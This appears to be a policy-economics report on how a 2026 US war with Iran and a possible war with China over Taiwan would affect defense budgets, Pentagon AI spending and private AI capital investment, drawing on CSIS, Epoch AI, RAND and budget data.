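Goolsbee (1998) argues in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that much of any increase in research spending goes to higher pay instead of more research, because salaries make up most research spending and training more scientists takes years. Using American wage surveys, he found that federal research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. He estimates that the usual measures of how well such funding works may therefore be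 30 to 50 percent too high.

Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that Goolsbee's data covered 1968 to 1994, and that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, did not. Computer makers without government contracts had to pay their electrical engineers more, which left them less money for research.

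The two findings are compatible. Moretti and colleagues measured how much companies spent, and part of any increase could have gone to higher wages. Their industry totals could also rise while some companies without contracts cut back. Public money seems likely to attract private research when the necessary people and equipment are available, and to raise prices when they are not.

Neither study covers data centers, where chips and servers cost far more than researchers' salaries. But Goolsbee's argument applies to any input whose supply cannot grow quickly. In a war over Taiwan, extra government spending could mostly raise the price of advanced chips.

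## The 2026 war with Iran and the $1.5 trillion budget request

The war with Iran is the first large American war since the AI investment boom began. It shows how Congress and the technology companies reacted to a real conflict, although the war did not shut down Taiwan's chip factories.

### The war and its cost

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April and a framework for peace in June. By August the peace deal had lapsed, according to MacCammon's *The Iran peace deal expires* (2026), and diplomacy had not produced a lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). On December 4 the US military was still blockading Iranian ports, and tankers were still coming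 under attack, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Iran's top security official said his government's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable.

The first 100 hours of the war cost $3.7 billion, according to Angelo (2026), and by mid-March congressional officials were discussing a funding request of up to $200 billion. The Pentagon's own estimates of the cost were much lower, at $25 billion in late April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Says US Has Spent $25 Billion on Iran War So Far* (2026), and $29 billion in May. On July 21 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a figure of $37.5 billion. PBS reported this as the cost to date and said it was probably an undercount, while NOTUS's *Iran War Has Cost the U.S. Nearly $38 Billion* reported it as the expected cost through the end of September.

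In June, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, put the cost at about $40 billion, close to the official estimate. Its figure includes $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion for repairing damaged bases. CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026) explains that forecasts in the hundreds of billions were wrong because, after the first few days, American forces switched to cheaper, shorter-range weapons and Iran launched far fewer missiles that had to be shot down. The war cost almost $900 million a day in its first 100 hours, but only about $260 million a day on average through July 21, if the $37.5 billion was the cost to date.

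That $37.5 billion is about 0.1 percent of GDP and less than 4 percent of the Pentagon's yearly budget. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend as much on capital projects in under three weeks. The blockade and the renewed fighting have probably raised the cost since July, but it would have to grow many times over to compare with the cost of the Korean War.

### A target set before the war

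On January 7, seven weeks before the war, President Donald Trump announced that the 2027 military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, in a statement quoted in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The $1.5 trillion is therefore a poor measure of how much the government requested because of the war.

The request combines $1.15 trillion in regular appropriations with $350 billion through reconciliation. The Pentagon's share of the total is $1.45 trillion. Regular appropriations bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democratic support, while reconciliation needs only a simple majority. The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military* argues that Democrats have long demanded matching increases for other programs in return for their votes, and that reconciliation avoids this.

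The White House also says the increase approaches those just before World War II, but it is much smaller as a share of the economy. Raising the budget from about $1.05 trillion to $1.5 trillion would take an extra 1.4 percent of GDP, compared with an extra 3.9 percent in fiscal 1941, the last full fiscal year before Pearl Harbor. By the same measure, the Korean War increase was more than six times as large as the one Trump requested.

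### What Congress did with the requests

Congress has been willing to support the regular part of the budget. In June the House Appropriations Committee approved about $1.072 trillion in the main defense bill, in line with the request, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026).

As of August, none of the committees' defense bills had addressed the $350 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). Before Congress can pass a reconciliation bill, both chambers must agree on a budget resolution that sets the bill's limits. The resolution the House passed in July allowed only $60 billion for defense. The Senate version had the same figure, but senators postponed the vote until after their August recess. Some Republicans wanted more for defense, others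 wanted spending cuts to pay for it, and several worried about voting on such a bill just before the midterm elections.

The White House asked for war money in a separate supplemental request on June 24, almost four months after the war began. It requested $87.6 billion, including $67.1 billion for the Pentagon. Lawmakers had strongly opposed an earlier request for more money, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Pentagon Tells US Lawmakers it Needs $80 Billion for Iran War* (2026).

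CSIS attributes only $32.7 billion of the $87.6 billion to the war. The request included $21 billion for munitions, for example, but CSIS estimates that only $7.6 billion of this would cover munitions use in the war. The rest would probably build up stocks for other theaters, such as the Pacific. The administration also added $11.1 billion for agriculture and $1 billion to renovate New York's Penn Station.

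Democrats opposed the supplemental because the war was unpopular and the Pentagon had not yet committed $75 billion of its 2025 reconciliation money. By August, CSIS thought the supplemental was unlikely to pass. Republicans were trying to put most of its priorities into the reconciliation bill instead, so the same $60 billion would have had to cover two requests totaling more than $400 billion for the Pentagon.

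By late October, defense officials and congressional staff were working on a budget of about $1.1 trillion, although the administration still said it wanted the full $1.5 trillion (Rainey, 2026, *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request*). Senate Republican leaders had warned that they lacked the votes for a party-line bill.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's November bill, at $1,072.7 billion, also stays within the regular request. The committee saved some of the at-risk programs by moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into regular funds, according to its *Defense, 2027*. It did not raise the total, so it must have cut a similar amount elsewhere.

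The Democrats' victory in the November midterms made a large reconciliation bill even less likely. A Democratic majority in either chamber would certainly block one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* (2026). The White House is changing its approach to the 2027 budget, according to Aviation Week's *Trump Administration Shifts Defense Budget Tactic Given Midterm Votes* (2026).

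As of early December, the Pentagon is still operating under a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps funding at the previous year's level. Under this law, the Pentagon cannot start new programs or increase production rates unless Congress grants an exception. The resolution expires on December 11, but Breaking Defense (2026) warns that Congress may pass another, pushing the final decisions into 2027.

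| Pentagon money for fiscal 2027, plus the 2026 supplemental | Requested (billions of dollars) | What Congress has supported |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funds | 1,100 | About the same, in committee bills |
| Reconciliation | 350 | 60, in budget resolutions |
| Supplemental | 67 | Unlikely to pass, as of August |

If the Pentagon ends up with $1.1 trillion, the increase over fiscal 2026 would be about $90 billion, a fifth or so of the $441 billion increase the administration requested. Regular funding would rise by 28 percent, from $857.6 billion, but most of that rise would replace the one-time reconciliation money in the 2026 budget.

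The same one-fifth would not apply to every war. The Iran war was relatively cheap and unpopular, it took place in an election year, and much of the request had little to do with it. In 1950, when lawmakers feared a third world war, Congress passed two large supplementals within about six months. But the Iran case shows that even during a war, a president's request can be hundreds of billions of dollars above what Congress will approve, so enacted budgets are a better starting point for estimating the money available for AI.

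### Weapons and AI in the request

The largest technology items depend heavily on the part of the request that Congress has resisted. The figures below come from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the White House, CSIS and an April article by Breaking Defense (2026). The munitions figure covers only reconciliation money, and some of the munitions are missile defense interceptors.

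| Purpose | Request (billions of dollars) | Part in reconciliation (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Shipbuilding | 65.8 | 7.7 at most |
| Drones and other autonomous systems | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| Munitions | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Golden Dome missile defense system | 17.9 | 17.1 |

The drone money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The request would give it about 240 times as much. Some of the money would pay for software that lets drones work together, but most would go to drones, defenses against enemy drones, and logistics.

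The $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure" is the item in the request most similar to the technology companies' capital spending. The Pentagon buys AI chips in small, disconnected clusters. It wants to move to large government-owned data centers, regional computing centers near its military commands, portable units in containers, and some facilities that contractors would own and run.

This is about 6 percent of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. As a share of GDP, it is about a third of the Manhattan Project's peak. The administration was ready to give AI computing about a tenth of the requested increase in the Pentagon's budget, whereas the government's most advanced research in the 1940s, at the Manhattan Project and the civilian research office, received 1 percent of World War II spending.

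The Senate committee favored weapons that already had suppliers and production lines. Of the nearly $69 billion it moved into regular funds, up to $40.6 billion went to new multiyear missile contracts, $9.4 billion to Golden Dome and $5.7 billion to the F-35 fighter. It also added $3 billion for the autonomy group. If all the missile money came from the reconciliation request, only about $10 billion was left for everything else, so most of the $46.0 billion for AI computing is not in the committee's bill.

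Even if Congress appropriated all the money, turning it into computing power would take years. The Congressional Budget Office expects 4 percent of the reconciliation request to be spent in the first year. At that rate, the Pentagon would spend about $2 billion of the AI infrastructure money in fiscal 2027.

The reconciliation request includes $20 billion for the Office of Strategic Capital, the Pentagon's investment bank, to support lending under a $200 billion authority that Congress granted in 2025. The appropriation covers the government's expected cost of making the loans rather than their full value, so it can support a much larger amount of private construction. The office aims to strengthen defense supply chains and critical technologies, which could include AI hardware. The request also includes money for chip production, with an emphasis on secure packaging, high-power devices and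 radiation-resistant chips. These are useful to the military but would not replace Taiwan's most advanced factories.

#### How the war squeezed software budgets

The war may have reduced some of the Pentagon's AI purchases. The military buys most of its command software from operation and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, fuel and repairs. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that the war drained those accounts. The Navy was already cutting exercises and flight hours months before the fiscal year ended. The supplemental had no dedicated money for AI software, though only weeks earlier Trump had ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy," without further detail.

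Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military, and acknowledges a commercial interest in more funding. He gives no figure for canceled software purchases, but the mechanism is plausible because a commander short of fuel money can postpone a software contract more easily than a patrol.

### Why figures for Pentagon AI spending differ

Published figures for the Pentagon's AI spending range from $4.2 billion to more than $100 billion. They cover different things, and some overlap.

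| Figure (billions of dollars) | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4.2 | One procurement line for sovereign AI infrastructure |
| 29.5 | The "AI Arsenal" plan for government data centers and supercomputers |
| 46.0 | All sovereign AI infrastructure |
| 58.5 | AI together with joint command and control |
| 90 | Defense Department contracts that mention AI |
| 102.5 | AI together with drones and defenses against them |

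The $4.2 billion comes from Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. Procurement is only one account that can pay for a data center, and the Pentagon put most of its defense-wide technology money in the research account. The $29.5 billion, from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, is probably another part of the $46.0 billion, because it pays for the same kind of government-owned infrastructure. If so, adding it to the total would count the same money twice.

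MeriTalk reports the $58.5 billion figure, which includes the $46.0 billion, and describes the spending as a multiyear effort. The other $12.5 billion covers systems such as Maven, which the military uses for command and control. The $102.5 billion is the Pentagon's whole reconciliation request for "next generation technology and autonomy," and drones account for more than half of it.

The $90 billion comes from Brookings (2026), which searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and attributed that amount to the Defense Department. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) puts the potential value of all federal AI contracts at $91.8 billion, up from $4.6 billion. A contract's potential value is the most the government could pay if it used every option, often over many years, so the $90 billion is probably a ceiling, and actual payments could be far smaller.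 The keyword search can also include large contracts in which AI plays a minor part and miss AI systems that officials describe in other words.

The $46.0 billion is the best of these figures to compare with corporate capex, but it is a request for several years of work, and almost all of it is new money. None of these figures measures how much the Pentagon actually spent on AI computing in 2026.

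### Private investment kept rising

Forecasts of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Much of that increase probably came before the war, since the four companies' early plans already totaled at least $640 billion.

Estimates kept rising after the fighting began, including TrendForce's between May and October. Higher component prices explain only part of the rise, because physical output was also growing. In August TrendForce raised its forecast for 2026 growth in AI server shipments to 31 percent.

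The companies' finances also stayed roughly on their prewar path. Their capital spending overtook their operating cash flow about when Epoch AI's trends had implied it would.

Nobody can know whether AI investment would have grown faster without the war, but the evidence rules out a large fall of the kind that a war over Taiwan might cause.

### How the war could have hurt AI

In April, six weeks after the war began, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) asked what would happen to AI computing if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. It concluded that the war would probably not be a huge problem for the industry unless it escalated dramatically. It considered three main threats: expensive energy, a helium shortage, and the loss of money and data centers in the Gulf.

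#### Energy

The closure of the strait disrupted about 20 percent of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. Gas prices rose by about 70 percent in Europe and Asia but stayed stable in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses. American export terminals were already running at full capacity, so foreign buyers could not bid more gas away from American customers.

Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's AI chips and their memory, generate 30 to 40 percent of their electricity from gas. But electricity is a small part of the cost of a chip. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, paid about $3 billion for electricity in 2024, less than 3 percent of its revenue. Even if the price had risen tenfold, the bill would have been less than 30 percent of revenue, compared with an operating margin above 50 percent. Epoch AI also expected Taiwan's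 government to ration other businesses before chip factories.

Operators of existing data centers could also afford higher electricity prices. At American prices, the electricity for one Nvidia H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year, while the chip rents for more than $15,000. Planned data centers in Europe and Asia were at greater risk, because a 10 to 20 percent rise in total costs could make some of them unprofitable. Epoch AI thought those projects might eventually move to the United States.

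#### Helium

Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and to keep unwanted gases away from them. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, mostly from Qatar, and the closure blocked those exports.

The semiconductor industry uses 24 percent of the world's helium, by one estimate, so the two-thirds still available was almost three times what chipmakers needed. Chipmakers could outbid most other users because their products are so profitable, though moving helium to the right factories might be difficult. South Korea said it had enough helium in reserve to last through June.

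#### Gulf money and data centers

Epoch AI considered the loss of Gulf investment the most important direct risk. Oil revenue finances the region's state investment funds, which hold more than $5 trillion in total. During the closure, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could still export more than 5 million barrels of oil a day by pipeline, compared with the 20 million that had passed through the strait each day before it. OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping for Gulf money, so a shortage could have affected frontier AI more than the rest of the industry.

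The sums were modest, however, compared with the whole buildout. Gulf investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion. Most of that money came from the hyperscalers' own cash and from bonds sold around the world.

Iran also attacked Oracle and Amazon data centers in the region, though these did not specialize in AI. It threatened Stargate UAE, a project for OpenAI that was planned to start with more than one gigawatt of capacity and eventually reach five. Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers. Companies could build elsewhere if the region became too dangerous.

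#### How the forecast held up

Eight months later, Epoch AI's main conclusion looks right. The companies raised their spending plans and chip supply kept growing even as the conflict continued. However, the disruption was milder than Epoch AI had imagined, because the strait did not stay fully closed. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil. That is about 100 days of normal prewar oil traffic.

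Gulf data centers remain under threat. On November 30, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's top security council, named American-owned AI data centers in the Gulf as targets, according to Global Rift's *Iran Calls the Blockade an Act of War. Now It's Testing It* (2026). A successful attack on Stargate UAE would be a serious loss for OpenAI but would affect only a small part of the $740 billion the four companies are investing.

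### A weak test of a war over Taiwan

The AI industry coped with the Iran war largely because its profits let it pay more for scarce supplies. A chipmaker could buy helium that would otherwise have gone to another industry, and a cloud company could move a project from the Gulf to Texas. Paying more works when a war removes only part of the supply of something that other buyers also use.

A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would remove nearly all new supply of the most advanced chips. AI companies might outbid phone makers for the remaining chips, but no other country could provide anything close to TSMC's output. Epoch AI rated the Iran war's risk to Asian chip factories as low, but the factories' importance to AI as critically high.

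Investors kept paying for data centers in 2026 because companies could still fill them with chips and sell the computing power. If deliveries of Taiwanese chips stopped, an empty data center would earn nothing, and lenders would have good reason to stop financing new ones. The Iran war is therefore decent evidence that expensive energy and a distant conflict do not end an AI boom, but it provides almost no evidence about how the boom would fare without those chips.

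## How far a war with China could raise the defense budget

The war with Iran cost less than 4 percent of the Pentagon's yearly budget. A war with China would cost much more, and the amount would depend mostly on how long the fighting lasted. The three levels below cover most of the range. Each adds to the current budget of about $1.0 trillion, in a $33 trillion economy.

| Level | Added per year (trillions of dollars) | Total budget (trillions of dollars) | Share of GDP |
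|---|---|---|---|
| Short war | 0.3 (range 0.2–0.5) | 1.3 | 4% |
| Long regional war | 2.9 at its peak | 3.9 | 12% |
| General mobilization | 12 at its peak | 13 | 39% |

The two larger increases equal those of the Korean War and World War II as a share of GDP. The short war needs a separate estimate because no past American war resembles it.

### A short war

At this level, the fighting ends within a few months and Congress pays for it with one or two supplemental appropriations. Much of the money would replace lost ships and aircraft. CSIS ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In the most plausible scenario, according to *Defending Taiwan* (Metz and Sand 2023), the defenders stopped the invasion, but the United States and Japan lost almost 400 combat aircraft and more than 40 ships in two weeks. Metz and Sand put the losses at about 7 percent of US combat aircraft and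 12 percent of the Navy's fleet.

If the American share of the losses was 350 aircraft at $100 million each and 35 ships at $2.5 billion each, replacing them would cost about $120 billion. Those prices are rough assumptions, and losing an aircraft carrier or two would raise the total. New munitions, base repairs, operations and medical care could easily double or triple the bill, which gives a working figure of $300 billion. The request could be larger, since officials at first discussed $200 billion for the much smaller war with Iran.

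The $300 billion is a one-time sum, and the Pentagon would spend most of it after the fighting ended. An increase of this size is very likely if the United States fights at all. Sending weapons without fighting, as in Ukraine, would be cheaper, but Metz and Sand doubt it would work because the shipments would have to get through a Chinese blockade.

### A long regional war

Here the fighting lasts a year or more, stays in the western Pacific, and persuades Congress to rearm for a longer struggle.

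Analysts disagree about whether a war would last that long. Bloomberg Economics, in a report republished by Insurance Journal (2026), considers a war of a few months plausible, partly because American stockpiles are limited. Metz and Sand think a quick American victory is possible but not the most likely outcome. A failed invasion might end Xi Jinping's rule, so he would have strong reasons to continue the war, perhaps with a blockade. According to a report described in the Taipei Times (2026), a defeated China would be "strongly tempted to relaunch the war."

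Predictions of a short war and a long war can be reconciled. If both sides ran out of missiles after a few months, the fighting might only pause while they rearmed, and Congress would then face the costs of a long war.

It is less clear whether a long war would cost as much as the Korean War did relative to the economy. The US armed forces more than doubled in size in the first year of that war. In *War with China*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola expect a war between ships, aircraft and missiles, with little fighting on land. Such a war would need fewer new soldiers. But even without a war, the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, which Congress set up, called for a defense effort comparable to the Cold War's. Kosiak (2025) takes this to mean perhaps 7 percent of GDP, which would be $2.3 trillion today, or $1.3 trillion more than the present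 budget.

An increase of $2.9 trillion is therefore plausible, but it is toward the high end for a regional war and would take two or three years to reach.

### General mobilization

Spending on the scale of World War II would require a war of several years, a government that directed much of industry, and a public that accepted rationing and much higher taxes. Metz and Sand think a long war with China could demand a similar commitment from taxpayers, given the likely losses and the difficulty of supplying forces across the Pacific. They note that the median household's income tax rate rose from 4 percent in 1940 to 19 percent in 1942.

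RAND's *War with China* gives a good reason for doubt. Earlier wars between great powers grew so large mainly because of land campaigns and strategic bombing aimed at conquest. The researchers consider both unlikely in a war with China, though they say their longest and most severe case might not be the upper limit.

The arms industry's limited capacity is another obstacle. Metz and Sand cite a US Navy estimate that China has 200 times America's shipbuilding capacity. American shipyards could not absorb a large part of $12 trillion a year, and building new ones would take years. The risk of nuclear war would also grow as the fighting widened, which gives both governments a reason to stop well before full mobilization. Spending at this level is very unlikely unless China attacks the American homeland on a large scale.

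### What countries at war spend now

The budgets of countries now at war are a more recent check on these levels. The shares of GDP below come from SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending worldwide. The last column applies the rise in each country's share to the American economy.

| Country | Share of GDP, 2016 | Share of GDP, 2025 | Same rise in the US (trillions of dollars a year) |
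|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% | 0.7 |
| Israel | 5.2% | 7.8% | 0.9 |
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% | 12 |

Ukraine's increase almost exactly matches the increase for general mobilization, and Ukraine is fighting for survival on its own territory. SIPRI counts military aid in the donor's budget, so the 40 percent figure excludes allies' aid to Ukraine.

Russia and Israel are better models for a country fighting a serious war that does not threaten to overrun it. Their increases in military spending fall between those in the short war and long regional war scenarios. These increases probably understate the effect of war because they are measured from 2016, when both countries already had large military budgets and Russia was already fighting in Syria. If the United States matched their total military spending of 7.5 to 7.8 percent of GDP, its defense budget would rise by about $1.5 trillion.

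Spending can also rise quickly without reaching Korean levels. Israel's military spending was 97 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to Politis' *Global Military Spending Nears $3 Trillion In 2025*. The same percentage increase would add almost $1 trillion to the American defense budget, so an increase of $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion is a safer guess for a long war over Taiwan than the full $2.9 trillion.

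### The war would shrink the economy

Published estimates of the cost of a US–China war mostly measure lost output. RAND researchers estimated that a year of severe fighting would reduce American GDP by 5 to 10 percent and Chinese GDP by 25 to 35 percent. They counted lost trade, consumption and income from foreign investment, but not destroyed weapons or the care of casualties, so their figures cannot be used to check an estimate of the defense budget.

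Bloomberg Economics puts the first-year loss from a war at 6.6 percent of GDP for the United States and $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 percent of GDP, for the world. The Taipei Times cites a much lower estimate of $2 trillion to $3 trillion from the research firm Rhodium. Bloomberg assumes that factories using chips cut output in line with chip supply. In its war scenario, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 percent. Chip stockpiles would reduce the loss, while a crash in AI shares and investment could make it larger than the model shows.

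These losses would slightly lower the estimated increase in the defense budget, which is calculated as a share of GDP. A 6.6 percent fall would reduce American GDP from $33 trillion to $30.8 trillion and lower the Korean-scale increase from $2.9 trillion to $2.7 trillion.

Lost tax revenue would be a bigger problem. According to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the government collected $4.8 trillion in the first 11 months of fiscal 2026, a pace of about $5.2 trillion a year. If receipts fell only by the same percentage as GDP, the Treasury would lose almost $350 billion a year, more than the supplemental for a short war. Receipts usually fall faster than GDP in a recession.

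A smaller economy would also raise defense spending as a share of GDP. Today's budget would rise from 3.1 to 3.3 percent of GDP with no new spending. In *How Much Is Too Much*, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) points out that something similar happened in Japan in 2020, when defense spending fell by 1.2 percent but its share of GDP rose because the economy shrank more.

A deep recession could make mobilization easier by leaving workers and factories idle, as in 1940. But many of those factories would be idle because they lacked chips, and weapons orders would not relieve that shortage.

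### Debt, interest and taxes

The United States began its two largest modern buildups with less debt and much lower interest costs. The 2026 figures below are projections from the Congressional Budget Office, and the others come from the federal budget's historical tables.

| Share of GDP | 1940 | 1950 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt held by the public | 44% | about 80% | 101% |
| Net interest | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
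| Yearly deficit | 3.0% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

Net interest will cost $1,039 billion in 2026, more than the regular defense budget. Federal debt is already close to the record of 106 percent of GDP set after World War II, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2026).

The next table assumes that Congress pays for each level of defense spending in one of two extreme ways, either by raising all federal taxes by the same percentage or by borrowing the full amount. The calculation ignores any fall in GDP.

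| Level | Tax increase with no new borrowing | Deficit with no new taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Short war | 6% | 7% of GDP |
| Long regional war | 55% | 15% of GDP |
| General mobilization | 230% | 42% of GDP |

The Treasury could borrow $300 billion for a short war without much difficulty, as it already borrows about $2 trillion a year.

A long regional war would be much harder to finance. If defense spending rose as it did in the Korean War and Congress borrowed all the money, the government would add about $6.3 trillion to its debt in three years. The debt would pass 120 percent of GDP, a level the Congressional Budget Office otherwise expects it to reach in 2036. At the present average interest rate of about 3.2 percent, interest on the new debt would cost $200 billion a year. If rates rose by one percentage point, interest on the whole debt would eventually increase by another $320 billion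 a year, because the Treasury constantly replaces old bonds with new ones.

Cutting other spending would help pay for a war less than it did in the 1950s. Interest and mandatory programs, such as pensions and health care, take up 75 percent of the federal budget, according to the House Budget Committee (2026). Annual appropriations for everything except defense total $996 billion. Cutting all of it, including funding for highways, schools, courts and medical research, would pay for only a third of a defense increase on the scale of the Korean War's.

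General mobilization would produce a deficit larger than the World War II peak of 30 percent of GDP unless Congress also raised taxes steeply. If Congress used the World War II mix of roughly 44 percent taxes and 56 percent borrowing, federal taxes would have to double, and the government would still borrow another 20 percent of GDP each year.

#### Could the country afford a permanent increase?

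The Quincy Institute, which favors a smaller military role abroad, estimates in *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Request* that a $1.5 trillion defense budget, if sustained, would raise federal debt to perhaps 275 percent of GDP by 2056. The Congressional Budget Office's baseline for that year is 175 percent.

The larger defense budget accounts for about 60 points of the 100-point difference. The Quincy Institute thinks the debt would reach about 215 percent even without that increase, because it expects Congress to make temporary tax cuts permanent and most of the new tariffs to disappear. Under the administration's plan, the defense budget would fall to $1.3 trillion in 2028, but the Quincy Institute doubts this.

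Advocates of higher spending point out that the US has spent a larger share of its GDP on defense before. Beaver (2026), in *President Trump’s Potential $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget*, notes that defense spending was 6 to 7 percent of GDP in the 1980s and up to 10 percent in the 1950s and 1960s. A $1.5 trillion budget would be about 4.5 percent of today's GDP.

AEI makes the more careful case, concluding that the country could double its defense budget provided Congress raised taxes or cut other spending. From 1954 to 1990, defense averaged 6.6 percent of GDP while the economy grew by 3.5 percent a year. AEI claims only that spending more than 6 percent did no harm, not that it caused the growth. It would reserve spending above 10 percent of GDP for the direst circumstances.

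AEI's argument about what the economy could bear is convincing, but since the Korean War Congress has shown little willingness to meet the condition that argument depends on. A wartime Congress would probably borrow first and put off dealing with the debt, so the debt seems unlikely to prevent a large budget increase in the first year or two. It would make a budget of several trillion dollars much harder to sustain for a decade, especially if interest rates rose.

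### How fast the money would move

The usual delay between approval and payment has also affected recent war funding. From 2022 to 2025 the Pentagon received $127 billion in supplemental funding to support Ukraine. By the end of 2025 it had paid out only $65.1 billion, or about half, according to SIPRI. If payments followed the Korean War pattern, the government would spend only about $760 billion extra in the first year of a long war.

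Spending on pay, fuel and transport comes first, and the military cannot postpone it once fighting starts. Weapons take much longer. According to Metz and Sand, a warship joins the fleet an average of six years after Congress funds it. At recent purchase rates, replacing the aircraft lost in the CSIS wargame would take three to four years, and the Navy might not replace its losses until the late 2030s.

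More money could not quickly fix a shortage of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and aircraft. In August 2026 Defense One reported that experts were warning the United States had too few of them to deter a war with China. The Navy's SM-6 and SM-3 IB interceptors take three to four years to produce, as do Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles, according to CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?*. If Congress paid for more interceptors in January 2027, many would arrive in 2030 or later. Until then, American ships and bases would have to rely on interceptors already in stock or on order.

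The war could slow production further by disrupting the supply of chips. Missiles and radars use many older chips, and Taiwan makes 31 percent of the world's less advanced logic chips. Bloomberg Economics assumes that China would also stop its chip exports, removing another 32 percent of the world's capacity for older chips.

### What the military would buy first

Military leaders would already have a long list of urgent needs when the new money arrived, and the CSIS wargame suggests the list would grow quickly. Only about half of American combat aircraft can fly at a given time, and about a third of Navy ships are available for operations. Metz and Sand calculate that two weeks of fighting could destroy a sixth of those aircraft and a third of those ships. Shipyards already have more repair work than they can finish on time, and bases as far away as Guam could need years of rebuilding.

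Supply ships would be another early expense. The Heritage Foundation's *Conclusions and Recommendations* concludes with high confidence that the United States could not sustain its forces in a war with China. Beaver, who also writes for Heritage, wants at least 15 more dry cargo ships and 20 more refueling ships. His list also includes large orders of missiles, bombers, fighters and submarines, but not AI data centers.

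These purchases would come first because commanders need them to keep fighting, and because officials can enlarge an existing missile order much faster than they can plan a new kind of program.

Replacing losses, refilling stocks and repairing bases would use up most of a $300 billion supplemental. With a budget on the scale of the Korean War, procurement and research would gain almost $1.7 trillion a year, about four times what they receive now, if they got 57 percent of the increase, as in fiscal 1951. Shipyards and missile factories could not absorb that much for several years, so Congress could also fund other projects, including AI, if officials had plans ready.

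## How much lost private AI investment the state could replace

An increase in defense spending on the scale of the Korean War's, about $2.9 trillion a year, would be more than twice what the largest American technology companies are likely to invest in 2027. The government could quickly help replace lost AI investment if the companies had stopped building because they ran out of money, but not if there were no more chips to buy.

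### Short of money or short of chips

In a money shortage, share prices fall, lenders charge more and customers spend less. Chip factories and construction firms lose orders but can still deliver, so government spending can put their idle capacity back to work.

In a chip shortage, technology companies may still have cash, but their suppliers cannot fill the orders. If the government spends more, it becomes another buyer for the same limited supply of chips.

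The price of renting computing power would help officials tell a shortage of money from a shortage of chips. It would fall if customers were short of money and rise if chips were scarce. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the hourly rental price of AI chips had risen by about 30 percent that year because supply was tight. Even without a war over Taiwan, then, the industry was closer to a chip shortage than a money shortage.

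Such a war would probably cause both. In Insurance Journal, Bloomberg Economics estimates the American loss at 6.6 percent of GDP, assuming that market volatility jumps about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That assumption looks mild, since TSMC's ten largest customers are worth $14 trillion, and Bloomberg acknowledges that the shock could be larger. It estimates that world output would fall by more than 15 percent, instead of 9.6 percent, if every industry that depends on chips stopped production.

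According to a 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, summarized by Finviz, a blockade alone could reduce American output by 11 percent and Chinese output by 16 percent. Surprisingly, the American loss is larger than in Bloomberg's estimate for a full war, probably because the two estimates make different assumptions about how well factories could cope without Taiwanese chips. The association also represents chipmakers, who benefit when policymakers in Washington worry about supply.

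None of these estimates gives the fall in AI capital spending, but a loss of half is a reasonable assumption. Chips, servers and networking equipment make up 60 to 65 percent of the hyperscalers' capital spending, and Bloomberg expects production of advanced electronics outside China to fall by 75 percent in a war. If equipment purchases fell by that much and nothing else changed, total capital spending would fall by 45 to 49 percent. In that case the companies would still have the money but not enough equipment to buy, so state funding would accomplish little.

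### Israeli technology funding since October 2023

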